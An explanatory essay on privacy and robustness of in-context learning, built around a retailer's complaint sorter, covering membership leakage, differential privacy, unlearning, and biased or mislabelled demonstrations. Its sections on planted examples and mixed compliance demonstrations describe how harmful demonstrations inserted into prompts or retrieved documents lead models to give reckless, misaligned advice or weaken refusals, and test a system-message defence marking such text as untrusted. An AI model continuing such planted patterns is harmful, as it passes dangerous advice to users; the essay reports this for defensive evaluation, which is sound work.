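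The complaints sorter can leak less per answer than a chat assistant, because one of four category names carries at most two bits of information. When Bhardwaj and colleagues asked for numbers from 1 to 10, the lists came out nearly the same whatever the PIN, and detection fell to chance. Wen and colleagues' results show that many queries can make up for short answers, so the retailer would do well to limit near-identical complaints from one sender. It should be more careful about which examples it puts in the prompt if the same model drafts replies to customers.

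### Leaving records out, or disguising them

Leaving a complaint out of the prompt is the only complete protection, and the firm should measure how much accuracy that would lose before it tries more complicated methods. Romijnders, Derakhshani and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen3-4B in *Private PoEtry* and found that eight real examples raised accuracy from 65.4% to 87.5% on AG News and from 68.4% to 80.5% on TREC. Those gains are over a prompt with no examples, so they don't show whether real examples work better than invented ones. Staff could write "You billed me for a desk that never came" and file it under Billing, which teaches the same rule as the lamp complaint without using a real customer's record. A few hundred complaints that staff have already sorted would be enough to compare no examples, invented ones and real ones. If invented examples come within a point or two of real ones,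 there isn't much of a case for using real ones.

The examples do have to be invented. A real complaint with a few words changed is still recognisable, as the reworded news articles were.

Redaction is weaker. Staff should strip out order numbers, addresses and names, if only because the prompt goes to the developer's servers, but what remains can still identify someone. Bhusal, Acharya and colleagues (2025), in *Privacy Preserving In-Context-Learning Framework for Large Language Models*, point to cases where a combination of secondary details linked a record to a person. *Privacy Guard & Token Parsimony by Prompt and Context Handling and LLM Routing* (2026) adds that language models can infer personal attributes from text that looks harmless, so automatically removing names is no longer enough. For example, "You still charge my late husband's account" identifies a recent widow even without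 her name. Redaction also does little against membership inference, because someone who has the original can redact it in the same way and submit the result.

### Combining answers from separate records

If the firm needs real complaints, it can spread them over several prompts and combine the answers. Duan and colleagues tried averaging the probabilities from each prompt and taking a majority vote. Each record sits in only one prompt, so the extra confidence it produces there has little effect on the combined answer. Their attack became little better than guessing.

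Kulkarni and colleagues adapted the method to retrieved demonstrations. Their system puts the nearest records into separate prompts, collects the most frequent words from the answers and asks the model for a final answer based on those words. In most cases this cut the true positive rate of their attacks, by up to a factor of five. Wen and colleagues report that leakage fell most when they combined defences applied to the examples, the instruction and the output.

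Running ten prompts takes roughly ten times as much compute as running one, and it still doesn't guarantee privacy. Suppose nine prompts split five to four between Billing and Delivery. Removing one complaint could flip one vote and change the result, and a patient observer could look for queries where the vote is that close. A defence that stops today's attacks may also fail against a better attack.

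### What differential privacy guarantees

Differential privacy sets a limit that holds against every attack, including ones nobody has thought of. It applies to methods with some randomness in them. A method A is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two stores of records D and D′ that differ in one record, and any set S of possible outputs,

Pr[A(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[A(D′) ∈ S] + δ

A small ε (epsilon) means that adding or removing one record barely changes the probability of any output. The δ (delta) allows for rare failures.

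When δ is zero, ε limits how much the method's output can reveal about whether Mrs Okafor's complaint is in the store. Any output is at most e^ε times as probable with her complaint as without it. If an observer initially thinks the complaint is as likely to be in the store as not, then by Bayes' rule the output can raise the odds that it is there from 1:1 to at most e^ε:1, a probability of e^ε / (1 + e^ε).

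| ε | Most certain the observer can become |
| --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 62% |
| 1 | 73% |
| 2 | 88% |
| 4 | 98.2% |
| 8 | 99.97% |

An ε of 8 rules out almost nothing for this observer, although it is still a mathematical guarantee. The inequality also caps the true positive rate at e^ε times the false positive rate, plus δ. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, an ε of 1 keeps the true positive rate below about 0.3%, and an ε of 4 keeps it below 5.5%. Ruling out a result like the 22.2% on AG News would require an ε under 5.4.

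Setting δ too high can undo the guarantee. Some papers set it to one divided by the number of records, which for the retailer is 0.0001. A method that picked one complaint at random and published it in full would still meet the guarantee at that value. Ngong, Reza and Near (2026), in *Differentially Private Multimodal In-Context Learning*, describe δ as typically smaller than this. The firm also needs to decide what counts as one record. If Mrs Okafor has written five complaints, a guarantee that covers each complaint separately can be five times weaker for her.

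Known attacks succeed far less often than the guarantee allows. Flemings, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Differentially Private In-context Learning via Sampling Few-shot Mixed with Zero-shot Outputs*, ran a membership test on Llama 3 3B with AG News. They scored it by how often a member ranked above a non-member, where guessing gives 50%. The test scored 78.2% with no protection, 50.4% at an ε of 1 and 51.8% at an ε of 8. Romijnders and colleagues saw a similar drop on school mathematics problems, from 93.9% to 53.5% at an ε of 1. The gap between these results and the guarantee means either that the methods protect better than anyone has proved or that the attacks are weak.

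An audit can narrow that gap. *ContextLeak* (2025) describes one in which the auditor plants a distinctive record in the private data with probability one half, then searches for queries that reveal whether it is there. The retailer could do this with an invented complaint. In each round, one employee tosses a coin to decide whether to include the complaint, and another queries the sorter and guesses from its answers whether the complaint is there. If the second employee is right in 90 rounds out of 100, the sorter leaks badly. A score near 50 shows only that this employee's queries didn't work.

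### Three private designs

The simplest private design is noisy voting. The firm builds, say, 25 prompts with a different complaint in each, and each prompt's answer counts as one vote. It then adds a random number to each category's total and returns the category with the highest result. One complaint can change only one vote, so noise of a few votes is enough to hide it. The noise rarely changes the winner when one category has a clear majority, but it often does when the leading category has only eight votes.

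Romijnders and colleagues compared noisy voting with their own "soft" version. The soft version limits how much any one prompt can contribute, adds up each answer's log-probabilities across the prompts, and samples an answer, favouring those with high totals. This preserves the difference between a prompt that gives an answer a 60% probability and one that gives it 100%. The comparison also included synthetic demonstrations, artificial examples that a model writes under differential privacy. All the private methods had an ε of 4.

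| Method | AG News | DBpedia | TREC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No examples | 65.4% | 71.2% | 68.4% |
| Noisy voting, 8 examples | 65.5% | 46.3% | 52.4% |
| Noisy voting, 25 examples | 85.3% | 85.7% | 76.7% |
| Soft voting, 8 examples | 86.3% | 87.3% | 78.9% |
| Synthetic demonstrations, from about 100,000 records | 79.8% | 81.9% | 76.3% |
| 8 real examples, no privacy | 87.5% | 89.9% | 80.5% |

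With eight examples, noisy voting did no better than using no examples, and on two of the datasets it did much worse. Soft voting scored only one to three percentage points below the unprotected prompt. But these results overstate its advantage over synthetic demonstrations, because the voting methods use an ε of 4 for each answer, whereas synthetic demonstrations use it once, however many answers follow.

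Bhusal and colleagues describe how to write such demonstrations:

1. Put each of s real complaints into a separate prompt that asks for a similar text.
2. Take each prompt's scores for the next token, limit them to a fixed range from −c to c, and average them.
3. Average the result with the scores from a public prompt that contains no real complaint.
4. Sample one token, add it to every prompt, and repeat until the text ends.

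By their analysis, one real complaint can shift any token's score by at most c/(2s). The sampling has to be random enough to hide a shift of that size over all T tokens of the synthetic complaint, and the randomness needed is proportional to √T / s. A synthetic complaint four times as long therefore needs twice the randomness, which makes the writing worse. Averaging over twice as many real complaints halves the randomness needed.

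Once the synthetic complaints exist, the retailer can put them in any number of prompts without further loss of privacy, because the real records aren't used again. Voting protects customers from people who see the answers, but it still sends the real complaints to whoever runs the model. The retailer could avoid this by generating the synthetic complaints with an open model on its own computers and sending the developer only those.

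Flemings and colleagues' design mixes predictions made with and without an example. For each token, it draws a few demonstrations at random from the store and computes the model's prediction with each one alone (one-shot) and with none (zero-shot). It then combines the scores:

mixed score = λ × one-shot score + (1 − λ) × zero-shot score

The example has no effect at λ = 0 and its full effect at λ = 1. The method picks the largest λ, up to 1.5, that keeps the mixed prediction within a set distance of the zero-shot prediction. It then multiplies the mixed predictions together and samples the next token from the product. This sampling provides the randomness, so no extra noise is needed.

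The researchers tested this with Gemma 2 2B on summaries of chat conversations, and scored the summaries by their word overlap with reference summaries. The score was 21.8 with no examples, 30.4 with four unprotected examples and 30.1 with mixing at a total ε of 2 for all 100 test conversations. They also used mixing to write private answers to public inputs, which then served as reusable demonstrations. This version scored 27.1, about three points lower than the first use of mixing, but it can answer unlimited queries.

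When privacy protection lowers quality only slightly, private data can look more useful than it is. In *Public Data Assisted Differentially Private In-Context Learning* (2025), Joo, Koh and Jung combined private and public examples to answer patients' medical questions with GPT-3.5. At an ε of 1, another model rated the answers 2.82 out of 5, against 2.86 for an ordinary prompt with four private examples. But answers produced with only public examples, from a different medical website, scored 2.75 and beat the private method on two of three measures of word overlap. The private method had a clearer advantage over public examples in summarising conversations, though some of that may have come from better-matched public data. A firm that has good public or invented examples should compare private data against those, rather than against a prompt with no examples.

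The retailer's access to the model also limits which designs it can use. Noisy voting needs only the text of each answer, so the retailer could use it with the model it has bought. The soft-voting and mixing designs need the model's token probabilities, which the retailer doesn't see.

### How queries spend the budget

Every answer that draws on the private records reveals a little more about them. Two releases with privacy budgets of ε₁ and ε₂ have a combined budget of at most ε₁ + ε₂. A hundred answers with an ε of 4 each would add up to 400, which is too large to give a meaningful privacy guarantee.

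A tighter formula, which Romijnders and colleagues use to add up the cost of the tokens in a response, works for repeated answers too. For T answers at ε₀ each,

total ε = T × ε₀ × (e^ε₀ − 1) + ε₀ × √(2T × ln(1/δ))

With δ at 0.00001, this formula gives a total ε of about 26 for a thousand answers at an ε₀ of 0.1, compared with 100 by simple addition. At an ε₀ of 0.01 the total is only 1.6, but the noise in a vote would have to be hundreds of votes wide. *Differentially Private In-Context Learning with Nearest Neighbor Search* (Koskela, Kulkarni and Zumot, 2025) reports the same problem at a much looser setting. With ten prompts per query and an ε of 0.5, the noise was already about as large as the whole vote.

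Their own remedy is to give each record a separate budget and retire the record when its budget runs out. This makes it possible to search for similar examples, because a query uses up only the budgets of the records it draws on. In their classification tests, each answer used ten prompts of four records, and each record was used only once. At that rate, the retailer's 10,000 complaints would last for 250 answers. The complaints most like everyday queries would also be used up first, leaving the less useful ones.

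The mixing design supports more queries, because it uses only a few records, drawn at random from a large store, to generate each token. When Flemings and colleagues raised the number of queries from 100 to 10,000 while holding ε at 4, the summaries' scores fell by only about one point. The operator still has to fix the number of queries in advance and replace the data once those queries are used up.

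For a service with no natural end, a one-time privacy loss is easier to manage. Besides synthetic text, Ngong and colleagues offer a version for models that read images. It averages the model's internal responses to hundreds of private examples, adds noise once, and inserts the noisy average whenever the model answers a query. On questions from blind users about their photographs, accuracy was 50% at an ε of 1, compared with 55% without privacy protection and 35% with no examples. The method requires access to the model's internals, which the retailer doesn't have.

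### Deleting a record from the prompt

Prompts may leak more data than fine-tuned weights, but data is far easier to remove from them. If a customer asks the retailer to remove a complaint, the weights don't need to change, provided that nobody trained on it. The retailer only has to choose its prompt examples as if the complaint had never been in the data store.

Deleting a record takes almost no work if the examples were selected at random. A deleted complaint has a 0.08% chance of being among the firm's eight examples, and if it is, staff draw a replacement at random. Deletion is harder when the selection depended on the whole store. A common method turns each record into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, groups similar records into clusters, and picks the record nearest the centre of each cluster. Removing one record can shift the centres and change the other choices, so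 exact deletion requires clustering all the remaining records again.

Muresanu, Thudi and colleagues (2024), in *Unlearnable Algorithms for In-context Learning*, avoid this with a method called ERASE, which rounds each cluster centre to the nearest point on a grid with a random offset. Removing one record from 10,000 moves a centre so little that its rounded position usually stays the same. The program then only has to replace the deleted record if it was one of the chosen examples, using the next nearest record in its cluster. If a rounded centre changes, the program has to cluster again, but this becomes rarer as the store grows, so the expected computation per deletion doesn't depend on the size of the store. A coarser grid reduces the computation needed for deletions but makes the clusters less accurate. In tests with LLaMA, ERASE matched or beat ordinary clustering on three of four tasks.

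The researchers compared it with SISA, a way of making fine-tuned models easier to correct. SISA splits the training data into shards, trains a separate model on each and combines their answers. Deleting a record requires retraining only the model whose shard held it, and on average repeating only half of that model's training run. With four shards, though, every query must go through four models.

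In-context learning also pays on every query. Muresanu and colleagues therefore ask how many queries a method can answer per deletion request before it costs more than ordinary fine-tuning:

break-even queries = (U_M − U_F) / (I_F − I_M)

On a task of judging whether sentences about sport are plausible, a deletion took 71 trillion arithmetic operations with fine-tuning and almost none with ERASE. Answering a query took 7.0 billion operations with fine-tuning and 20.7 billion with ERASE using two demonstrations, a difference of 13.7 billion. Dividing 71 trillion by 13.7 billion gives a break-even point of about 5,200 queries per deletion, below which two-shot ERASE requires less computation in total.

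The break-even point varies a great deal. It was about 2,500 on one task with longer texts, and the reported computation figures put it at about 440 on another with longer texts still (the paper's table gives 40, apparently a slip). Adding demonstrations also lowers it. Using eight on the sports task would bring it down to roughly 1,300, if each adds as much computation as the first two. For a retailer that sorts 1,000 complaints a day and gets one deletion request a week, fine-tuning would then take less computation. A larger training set would raise the break-even point, and handling several deletions in one retraining run would lower it.

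For private data, cost probably shouldn't decide between fine-tuning and prompting. Fine-tuning did better in the membership tests on GPT-2 XL, but the firm can't easily remove records from the resulting weights. Prompting with a fixed set of eight invented complaints avoids both membership leakage and the removal problem. If real complaints are necessary, a fixed random selection exposes eight customers, while a similarity search exposes 10,000 but may be more accurate. Fine-tuning makes most sense for records that the firm is confident it will never have to delete.

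Muresanu and colleagues note that an outsider may be unable to check that exact deletion happened, and that someone who can compare the system before and after may be able to infer what was deleted. If Mrs Okafor's complaint helped to produce private synthetic demonstrations, deleting it from the store does not remove its influence on them. Differential privacy only limits that influence, and writing new demonstrations from the remaining complaints uses more of everyone else's privacy budget.

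There will also be copies of the complaint outside the prompt. The firm may have logged every prompt it sent, and the developer may have kept its own logs. The search index holds a numerical version of the complaint, which staff have to delete along with the row in the store. They also have to recompute any key–value cache of the eight examples from the deleted complaint onwards. Whether the law requires all of this is a separate matter, but the firm can't do any of it without a record of where each complaint went. It should start keeping that record before the first complaint goes into a prompt.

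## Testing how examples in the prompt change the model's behaviour

Using invented complaints as examples keeps customers' records out of the prompt, but the examples can still make the sorter behave badly. A model copies the layout of the examples and also infers from them what kind of answer should come next. A model that answered carefully in its developer's safety tests may therefore answer recklessly after eight reckless examples.

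Many examples of an assistant answering harmful requests in one prompt can weaken a model's refusals. In *What Do Safety-Aligned LLMs Learn From Mixed Compliance Demonstrations?*, Dai and Patel (2026) showed four open models a conversation in which an assistant had answered a mixture of harmless and harmful requests, then made a new harmful request. Adding harmless examples made Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 4 31B refuse more often and GPT-OSS 20B refuse very slightly less often, with no clear effect on OLMo 3.1 32B. Harmless examples therefore didn't have the same effect as harmful ones, which suggests the models had learned more than that the assistant answers requests. Examples near the end of the conversation had more effect than earlier ones. Some models also copied the examples' formatting while refusing the request. Because the same examples can have opposite effects on two models, a test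 on one model is weak evidence of how another will behave.

Examples can mislead a model when someone has labelled them wrongly, when the set is unbalanced even though every label is correct, or when an attacker has planted them.

### Wrong labels

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Are Not a Silver Bullet*, put 16 labelled records in front of each query and varied both the labels and the people described. In one task, the model had to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000. The researchers flipped some of the labels on purpose, because earlier work had proposed this as a way to make predictions fairer. These are the models' accuracies, averaged over three runs:

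| Model | No examples | Random examples, true labels | Some labels flipped |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 83.4% | 82.7% | 53.6% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 74.6% | 81.3% | 56.9% |
| Qwen3-Max-Thinking | 82.4% | 81.9% | 70.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 77.7% | 84.2% | 79.0% |

On this task, GPT-5 gained nothing from correct examples and lost 29 percentage points with flipped ones. Gemini 2.5 Flash did slightly better with flipped labels than with no examples. The flips followed a pattern, such as giving the favourable label to people from the disadvantaged group. One or two random labelling errors would probably do less damage.

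A wrong label on an example in the complaints sorter's prompt would be hard to notice. If somebody labels the complaint about the lamp that never arrived as Delivery, the sorter may start putting every complaint about a charge for missing goods under Delivery. Each answer would still be a valid category name, so the software that checks the output would accept it.

### Skewed examples

Correct labels can also mislead a model if one of them appears too often. In *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt*, Ahmad, Ahmed and Citi (2026) used Llama 3.1 8B to judge whether answers to questions about videos matched the reference answers. They kept the same 200 answers and changed only the four examples in the judge's prompt. With three of the four marked "yes", the judge accepted 86.0% of the answers, while human reviewers accepted 56.5%. It wrongly accepted 66 and wrongly rejected only 7. With three of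 the four marked "no", it accepted 58.0%, close to the human figure.

Ahmad and colleagues suggest that the model already leaned towards "yes", so a skew towards "yes" in the examples added to the lean and a skew towards "no" mostly cancelled it. That is plausible, but they tested only one set with mostly "yes" labels, and it also had a different mix of question types. They found a similar jump on a second dataset, but they used the same set of examples. A firm that uses a model to grade draft replies should take particular care, since people tend to pick good replies as examples.

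A set of examples can also have the right number of each label and still link a label to a group of people. The retailer's original prompt has two complaints in each category, but the customer with the hearing aid and the customer with an illness are both under Service, and nobody in the other three categories mentions their own health. A model could infer that complaints from ill or disabled customers belong under Service. A deaf customer with a broken doorbell might then reach the service team instead of someone who could replace it.

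In *BiasICL*, Xu, Janizek and colleagues (2025) found this kind of effect when commercial models judged photographs of skin lesions. They varied how often the examples showed cancer in patients with light skin and in patients with dark skin. Cancer was about equally common in both groups in the test photographs, but the models' predictions for the two groups differed by up to 30 percentage points. Equal cancer rates in the examples didn't fully solve the problem, since GPT-4o had almost no gap without examples but predicted cancer about 10 points more often for dark skin after balanced ones. These models are now old, and the test set had only 104 photographs.

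Li and colleagues measured what balancing achieves on six tasks, using GPT-4o-mini. One of their measures compares true positive rates between groups:

gap = | P(predicted favourable | group A, truly favourable) − P(predicted favourable | group B, truly favourable) |

For credit, the favourable outcome is that a customer doesn't default. A gap of 20 points means that the model recognises reliable customers in one group 20 points more often than in the other. In the balanced sets, half of the 16 examples came from the disadvantaged group and half had the favourable label. The gaps, in percentage points, were:

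| Prediction and groups compared | No examples | Random examples | Balanced examples |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Income, by sex | 17.9 | 7.9 | 9.6 |
| Income, by race | 16.1 | 7.6 | 9.1 |
| Reoffending, by sex | 14.9 | 19.6 | 2.6 |
| Reoffending, by race | 77.8 | 52.4 | 67.5 |
| Credit default, by sex | 19.4 | 2.8 | 3.3 |
| Credit default, by age | 2.3 | 8.7 | 7.0 |

Balanced examples narrowed the gap on five of the six tasks compared with no examples. But they did better than random examples on only two, so most of the improvement seems to come from having examples at all. Some of these differences are small enough to be noise. Balancing is worth trying, since it greatly narrowed the gap between the sexes on reoffending, but it can still leave a model unfit for use, as the 67.5-point gap by race shows. Conventional classifiers trained on all the records were, on average, more accurate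 and fairer.

The definition of balance is also loose, because a set could meet it even if every favourable example came from the same group. The retailer should therefore balance the categories within each group of customers as well as overall.

Balancing the examples has a limited effect, partly because the model already has biases of its own. Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues (2025), in *Bias after Prompting*, tested whether four open models linked pronouns to stereotypically male or female jobs. Changing the number of examples, the jobs in them and how stereotypical they were could reduce the bias, but its pattern across 40 occupations barely changed, with a correlation of at least 0.90 between the bias before and after prompting. Choosing examples separately for each query doesn't reliably help either. In *Fairness in Multi-modal Medical Diagnosis with Demonstration Selection* (2025),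 existing selection methods gave inconsistent results, and less balanced examples tended to go with larger gaps (a correlation of 0.67). The retailer could have the same problem if it searches for similar complaints, because these may come from similar customers.

The choice of test set also affects how fair a model appears. Li and colleagues warn that many earlier studies used test sets with equal numbers from each group and label, which made models look fairer than they would in use. When income predictions were compared by race, the average gap was 9.0 points on a balanced test set and 17.2 on a random one. By sex, the gaps were similar, at 9.3 and 8.9. The measure is calculated separately for the truly favourable cases in each group, so changing the mix shouldn't by itself change the result much. The larger gap by race on the random set is more likely due to noise, because a random sample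 of 512 people contains few high earners from the smaller racial group. The measure ignores the sign of the difference between groups, so noise tends to increase it. For the overall rate of favourable predictions, where the mix does matter, the random test set gave about twice the gap on both tasks.

### Planted examples

Suppose the retailer starts using the model to draft replies, with past replies as demonstrations. A customer could write fake replies into a complaint, or somebody could put bad ones in a document that the model retrieves. In *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested how much the effect of harmful text depends on the form it takes.

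They took eight answers that gave reckless financial advice and presented them in two ways. In the first, each answer followed its original question as a worked example, and the prompt ended with a new question and an open slot for the assistant's answer. In the second, the same answers appeared word for word, without the questions, as snippets of documents to consult. They repeated this with ten separate sets of eight answers, and did the same with dangerous advice about extreme sports. After each set, they asked Gemini 3.1 Pro the same 64 questions, many of them on unrelated subjects. Claude Opus 4.8 graded Gemini's answers, which counted as misaligned if they were coherent but scored below 30 out of 100 for alignment.

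After the financial examples, 30.6% of the answers were misaligned, compared with 0.6% when the same text was presented as documents, a gap of 30.0 percentage points. For sports the gap was 31.6 points, and the rate after documents was again under 1%. All ten sets produced a gap, from 11 to 41 points for finance and from 20 to 44 for sports. One question came from someone who felt isolated after moving abroad. After the worked examples, Gemini advised cutting off all contact with friends and family at home, whereas after the documents it suggested learning a few phrases and getting to know people.

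The result also held on the 35 of the 64 questions that didn't touch on money, health or danger, where the rates for finance were still 28.6% and 1.1%. Human reviewers who couldn't see which form had produced an answer judged 31.3% of a sample misaligned after the financial examples and none after the documents.

The two forms differ in several ways, so Liu and colleagues changed them one at a time, using one set of financial answers:

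| How the eight answers appeared | Misaligned answers |
| --- | --- |
| Worked examples with an open answer slot | 37.5% |
| Documents | 0% |
| Questions and answers, labelled as bad examples | 0% |
| Questions and answers, labelled as other people's cases | 0.8% |
| A log of the assistant's replies | 3.9% |
| The log, with an instruction to continue in the same way | 52.3% |
| The documents, with the same instruction | 68.0% |

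The effect depended on the content of the text and on whether the prompt presented it as behaviour to continue. The question-and-answer layout made no difference by itself. The same instruction after documents of sound advice produced no misaligned answers. Real earlier turns in a conversation had little effect alone, with 0% to 4.8% of answers misaligned, so a bad reply in the chat history is less dangerous than the same reply in a set of worked examples.

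The gap also depends on the model. Grok 4.1 gave misaligned answers 10.9% of the time after the financial examples and never after the documents. Kimi K2.5 showed a small gap with examples of false beliefs and almost none with finance. A range of smaller open models showed no gap. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Qwen3.5 showed none either, but the tests of these three commercial models had only 32 answers in each condition, so a true rate of misaligned answers of up to about 9% could still have produced none.

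Adding more examples didn't make the effect stronger. With one set of financial advice, Gemini's rate was about 40% after two, four or eight examples but only 7.8% after 64, as it began to refuse. This comparison can't separate the effect of the number of examples from that of their content, but it suggests that a prompt with eight demonstrations, like the retailer's, is long enough to be at risk.

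### Marking material as untrusted

If the harm comes from the model treating text as behaviour to continue, the operator can tell it not to do so. Many services accept a system message, a separate set of instructions that the model should follow over the user's text. Liu and colleagues wrote user messages that told Gemini to continue the harmful pattern, some with a false claim of authority. They then sent the same messages again with a system message that described the block of text as untrusted evidence.

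Without the system message, between 40.0% and 56.2% of the answers were misaligned, depending on the subject and the type of attack. With it, none of the 105 answers in each of the four conditions were misaligned, though the true rate could still be as high as about 3.5%. The model could still use facts from the marked text. In a separate check, it found a verification code there in all 64 attempts.

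These are very good results for a few sentences of text, but the researchers tested only fixed attacks on one model. An attacker who could see the system message and keep trying might get round it. The message also changes both the description of the text and the priority of the instructions, so it isn't clear which change helped. On Grok, changing the source of the text seemed to help by itself. With an instruction to continue the pattern, Grok gave misaligned answers 35.2% of the time when the financial advice appeared as the assistant's earlier replies, but only 1.0% when it appeared as output from a tool. Gemini did badly with both.

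The retailer should mark every new complaint as untrusted, since an outsider wrote it and the model only needs to sort it. Whether to mark the demonstrations is harder to decide. A demonstration works because the model follows it, and a message that stops the model from following bad examples may also stop it from learning from good ones. Finding a code in a passage is a different skill from picking up the retailer's rule about missing goods, so the retailer has to measure how much accuracy it would lose by marking the demonstrations.

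### Putting a limit on the damage

A firm may not know which of its examples are bad. Wynn, Jazbec and colleagues (2025), in *Controlling the Risk of Corrupted Contexts for Language Models via Early-Exiting*, propose a way to limit the average harm without finding them. Their baseline is the same model with no examples, which developers have usually tested more thoroughly than any particular prompt. For each query, they compare the loss with the context and without it:

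extra loss = loss with context − loss without context

For the sorter, the loss is 1 for a wrong category and 0 for a right one. The extra loss is then 1 when the examples change a right answer to a wrong one, −1 when they change a wrong answer to a right one, and 0 otherwise.

The method builds on evidence that false examples do much of their damage late in the model's processing. A language model passes text through a stack of layers, and with false examples its accuracy often peaks partway up the stack and then falls. The procedure is:

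1. Collect calibration cases, each with a query, its correct answer and a context like those the model will meet in use, whether good or bad.
2. Choose a confidence threshold λ. From halfway up the stack, check the model's confidence in its answer after each layer, and stop at the first layer that reaches λ.
3. If no layer reaches λ, ignore the context and answer without it.
4. Repeat for other values of λ, and keep one for which a statistical test shows that the average extra loss is within a chosen tolerance ε.

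The guarantee is that

Pr(average extra loss on new cases ≤ ε) ≥ 1 − δ

The operator chooses both ε and δ. If ε is 0.05 and δ is 0.1, there is at least a 90% chance that the calibrated threshold keeps the error rate no more than five percentage points above the baseline. Wynn and colleagues tried the method on eight classification tasks with four Llama models, using correct labels in half of the prompts and scrambled ones in the rest. The average extra loss stayed within the tolerance on every task.

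An average can hide a lot of harm, though. Suppose good examples cut the sorter's errors by 10 points, bad ones raise them by 15, and one prompt in ten is bad. The average extra loss is 0.1 × 15 − 0.9 × 10 = −7.5 points, which meets any positive tolerance, but customers whose complaints are sorted with a bad prompt still get a much worse service. Wynn and colleagues say that the guarantee doesn't cover bad examples taken alone, or the worst prompt. The guarantee also doesn't make the baseline fair. GPT-4o-mini had a 77.8-point racial gap on reoffending with no examples, and a method that stays close to that baseline could preserve the gap.

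The guarantee also assumes that new cases, including both their contexts and their queries, come from the same distribution as the calibration cases. A rush of delivery complaints at Christmas could break this assumption, and so could a new member of staff who labels complaints differently. An attacker has a motive to break it by planting something unlike anything in the calibration set.

The retailer can't stop its bought-in model halfway through the layers, but it can still compare the sorter with and without examples. Take one fixed prompt and n past complaints, none of which appears in the prompt. If d is the average extra loss on those complaints, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound for averages, gives

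true extra loss ≤ d + √(2 ln(1/δ) / n)

with probability at least 1 − δ. For 5,000 complaints and a δ of 0.05, the added margin is about 3.5 points. If the examples cause one extra error per hundred complaints in the test, the firm can be 95% confident that they cause no more than 4.5 per hundred on similar complaints. It has to choose the prompt before the test. If it tries ten prompts and keeps the best, it should divide δ by ten, which widens the margin to about 4.6 points.

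### A test grid for the complaints sorter

That check is for the final prompt. To find out which kinds of bad example the sorter can tolerate, staff can make the examples bad on purpose:

| Examples | What goes into the prompt | What to compare |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | The instruction and the new complaint | The baseline for every other row |
| Good | Eight invented complaints, two per category, with labels that two people have checked | Whether examples help at all |
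| Mislabelled | The same eight, with a Billing label and a Delivery label swapped | How far two slips spread |
| Skewed by category | Five Billing complaints and one from each other category | Whether Billing receives too many complaints |
| Skewed by customer | Two per category, but both Service complaints mention a disability and no others do | Whether a disability changes the category |

Each row with examples runs in two forms. The first presents the examples as ordinary demonstrations. The second presents them as reference material, in a block headed "past cases" that a system message marks as untrusted information. The new complaint is marked as untrusted in every run, so the two forms differ only in how they treat the examples.

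One set of examples per row isn't enough. When Ahmad and colleagues changed the single example in their prompt, the share of answers the judge accepted varied by 18 percentage points across five draws. Staff should write five sets for each row and shuffle the order within each set. That makes 40 runs with examples and one without.

Each run could use the same 300 past complaints, with names and addresses removed, and 100 pairs of invented ones. The two complaints in a pair are identical except that one mentions a disability, for example "My doorbell is broken" and "I'm deaf and my doorbell is broken". Both belong in the same category, so any difference in the answers is a fault. Using invented pairs also avoids having to find enough disabled customers in a random sample. The whole grid needs 20,500 one-word answers. Testing on 300 past complaints should reveal a 10-point drop in accuracy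 but could easily miss a 2-point one.

Staff should record the share of complaints sorted correctly, the share sent to each category and the share of pairs that the sorter puts in different categories. If the sorter does no better with good examples than with none, the firm should leave examples out, since they can only do harm. If mislabelled examples cause many errors as demonstrations but few as reference material, and good examples keep most of their benefit as reference material, reference material is the better choice. If good examples lose their benefit when marked as untrusted, the firm is better off with a small fixed set of demonstrations that several people have checked.

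A firm that chooses examples by searching its store should use the search results for the "good" row, then add some mislabelled complaints to a copy of the store and run the search again. If the model also drafts replies, the firm should add a row of reckless past replies to the grid and have staff read the model's answers to questions on other subjects, because the kind of change that Liu and colleagues found can't show up in a category name.

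Staff should repeat the baseline, the good row and the pairs when they swap one demonstration, and the whole grid when the developer replaces the model.

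## Working out what a removal request requires

Once the retailer's systems are in use, people will ask the firm to make the systems forget things. A customer, a music publisher and a regulator can each mean something different by "forget". A firm that carries out the wrong kind of removal may spend a lot of money and still not give the person what they asked for.

### Three requests that sound alike

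Suppose the retailer has fine-tuned a model on its 10,000 complaints, and Mrs Okafor asks it to delete hers. She is asking the retailer to erase the influence of one particular record. It succeeds if it ends up with the kind of model it would have had if her complaint had never been in the training data. That model may still sort complaints about dead relatives' accounts well, because other customers have written in about the same thing.

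A music publisher might find that the retailer's reply-drafting assistant will print a song's lyrics, and want it to stop. The removal succeeds if the assistant doesn't print the lyrics no matter how a user asks, even if the weights still hold them.

A government might ask the model's developer to remove a capability, such as the ability to help someone build a weapon. Nobody can list the training records behind that capability, because the relevant chemistry is scattered across textbooks that the model needs for other purposes. The developer succeeds if the model fails at the task, even on questions nobody has tried before and when a determined user supplies hints.

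Shumailov and colleagues make a similar distinction. Unlearning for privacy starts from a forget set, the exact training records whose influence must be removed, while unlearning for content regulation starts from a behaviour the developer doesn't want, regardless of which records the model learned it from.

Doing one of these jobs doesn't do the others. Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) explain in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* that a developer can delete every record containing a phone number and retrain, and the model may still produce the number because it has learned what phone numbers look like. A model retrained without one person's records could also reveal something about her health if a user supplies her age and address and the model has learned about similar people. They also cite the image model CommonCanvas. Its developers used no unlicensed copyrighted pictures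 of Mickey Mouse, but it can still draw him because he appears in people's personal photographs.

Stopping a model from outputting personal data doesn't erase the data from its weights, and it can require the firm to keep more data. A filter that blocks Mrs Okafor's name has to keep her name on a list, which is a problem if she asked the firm to erase it.

### Exact and approximate unlearning

Erasing the influence of records has a formal definition, which Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, set out as follows. Let D be the training data, F the forget set and R everything in D except F. Training involves random choices, such as the order of the records, so two runs on the same data give different weights. Train(R) therefore stands for a whole distribution of possible models. An unlearning procedure takes M, the model trained on D, together with F, and returns a new model. The procedure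 is exact if, for every D and F,

distribution of Unlearn(M, F) = distribution of Train(R)

It is approximate if the two distributions are close:

Dist(distribution of Unlearn(M, F), distribution of Train(R)) ≤ τ

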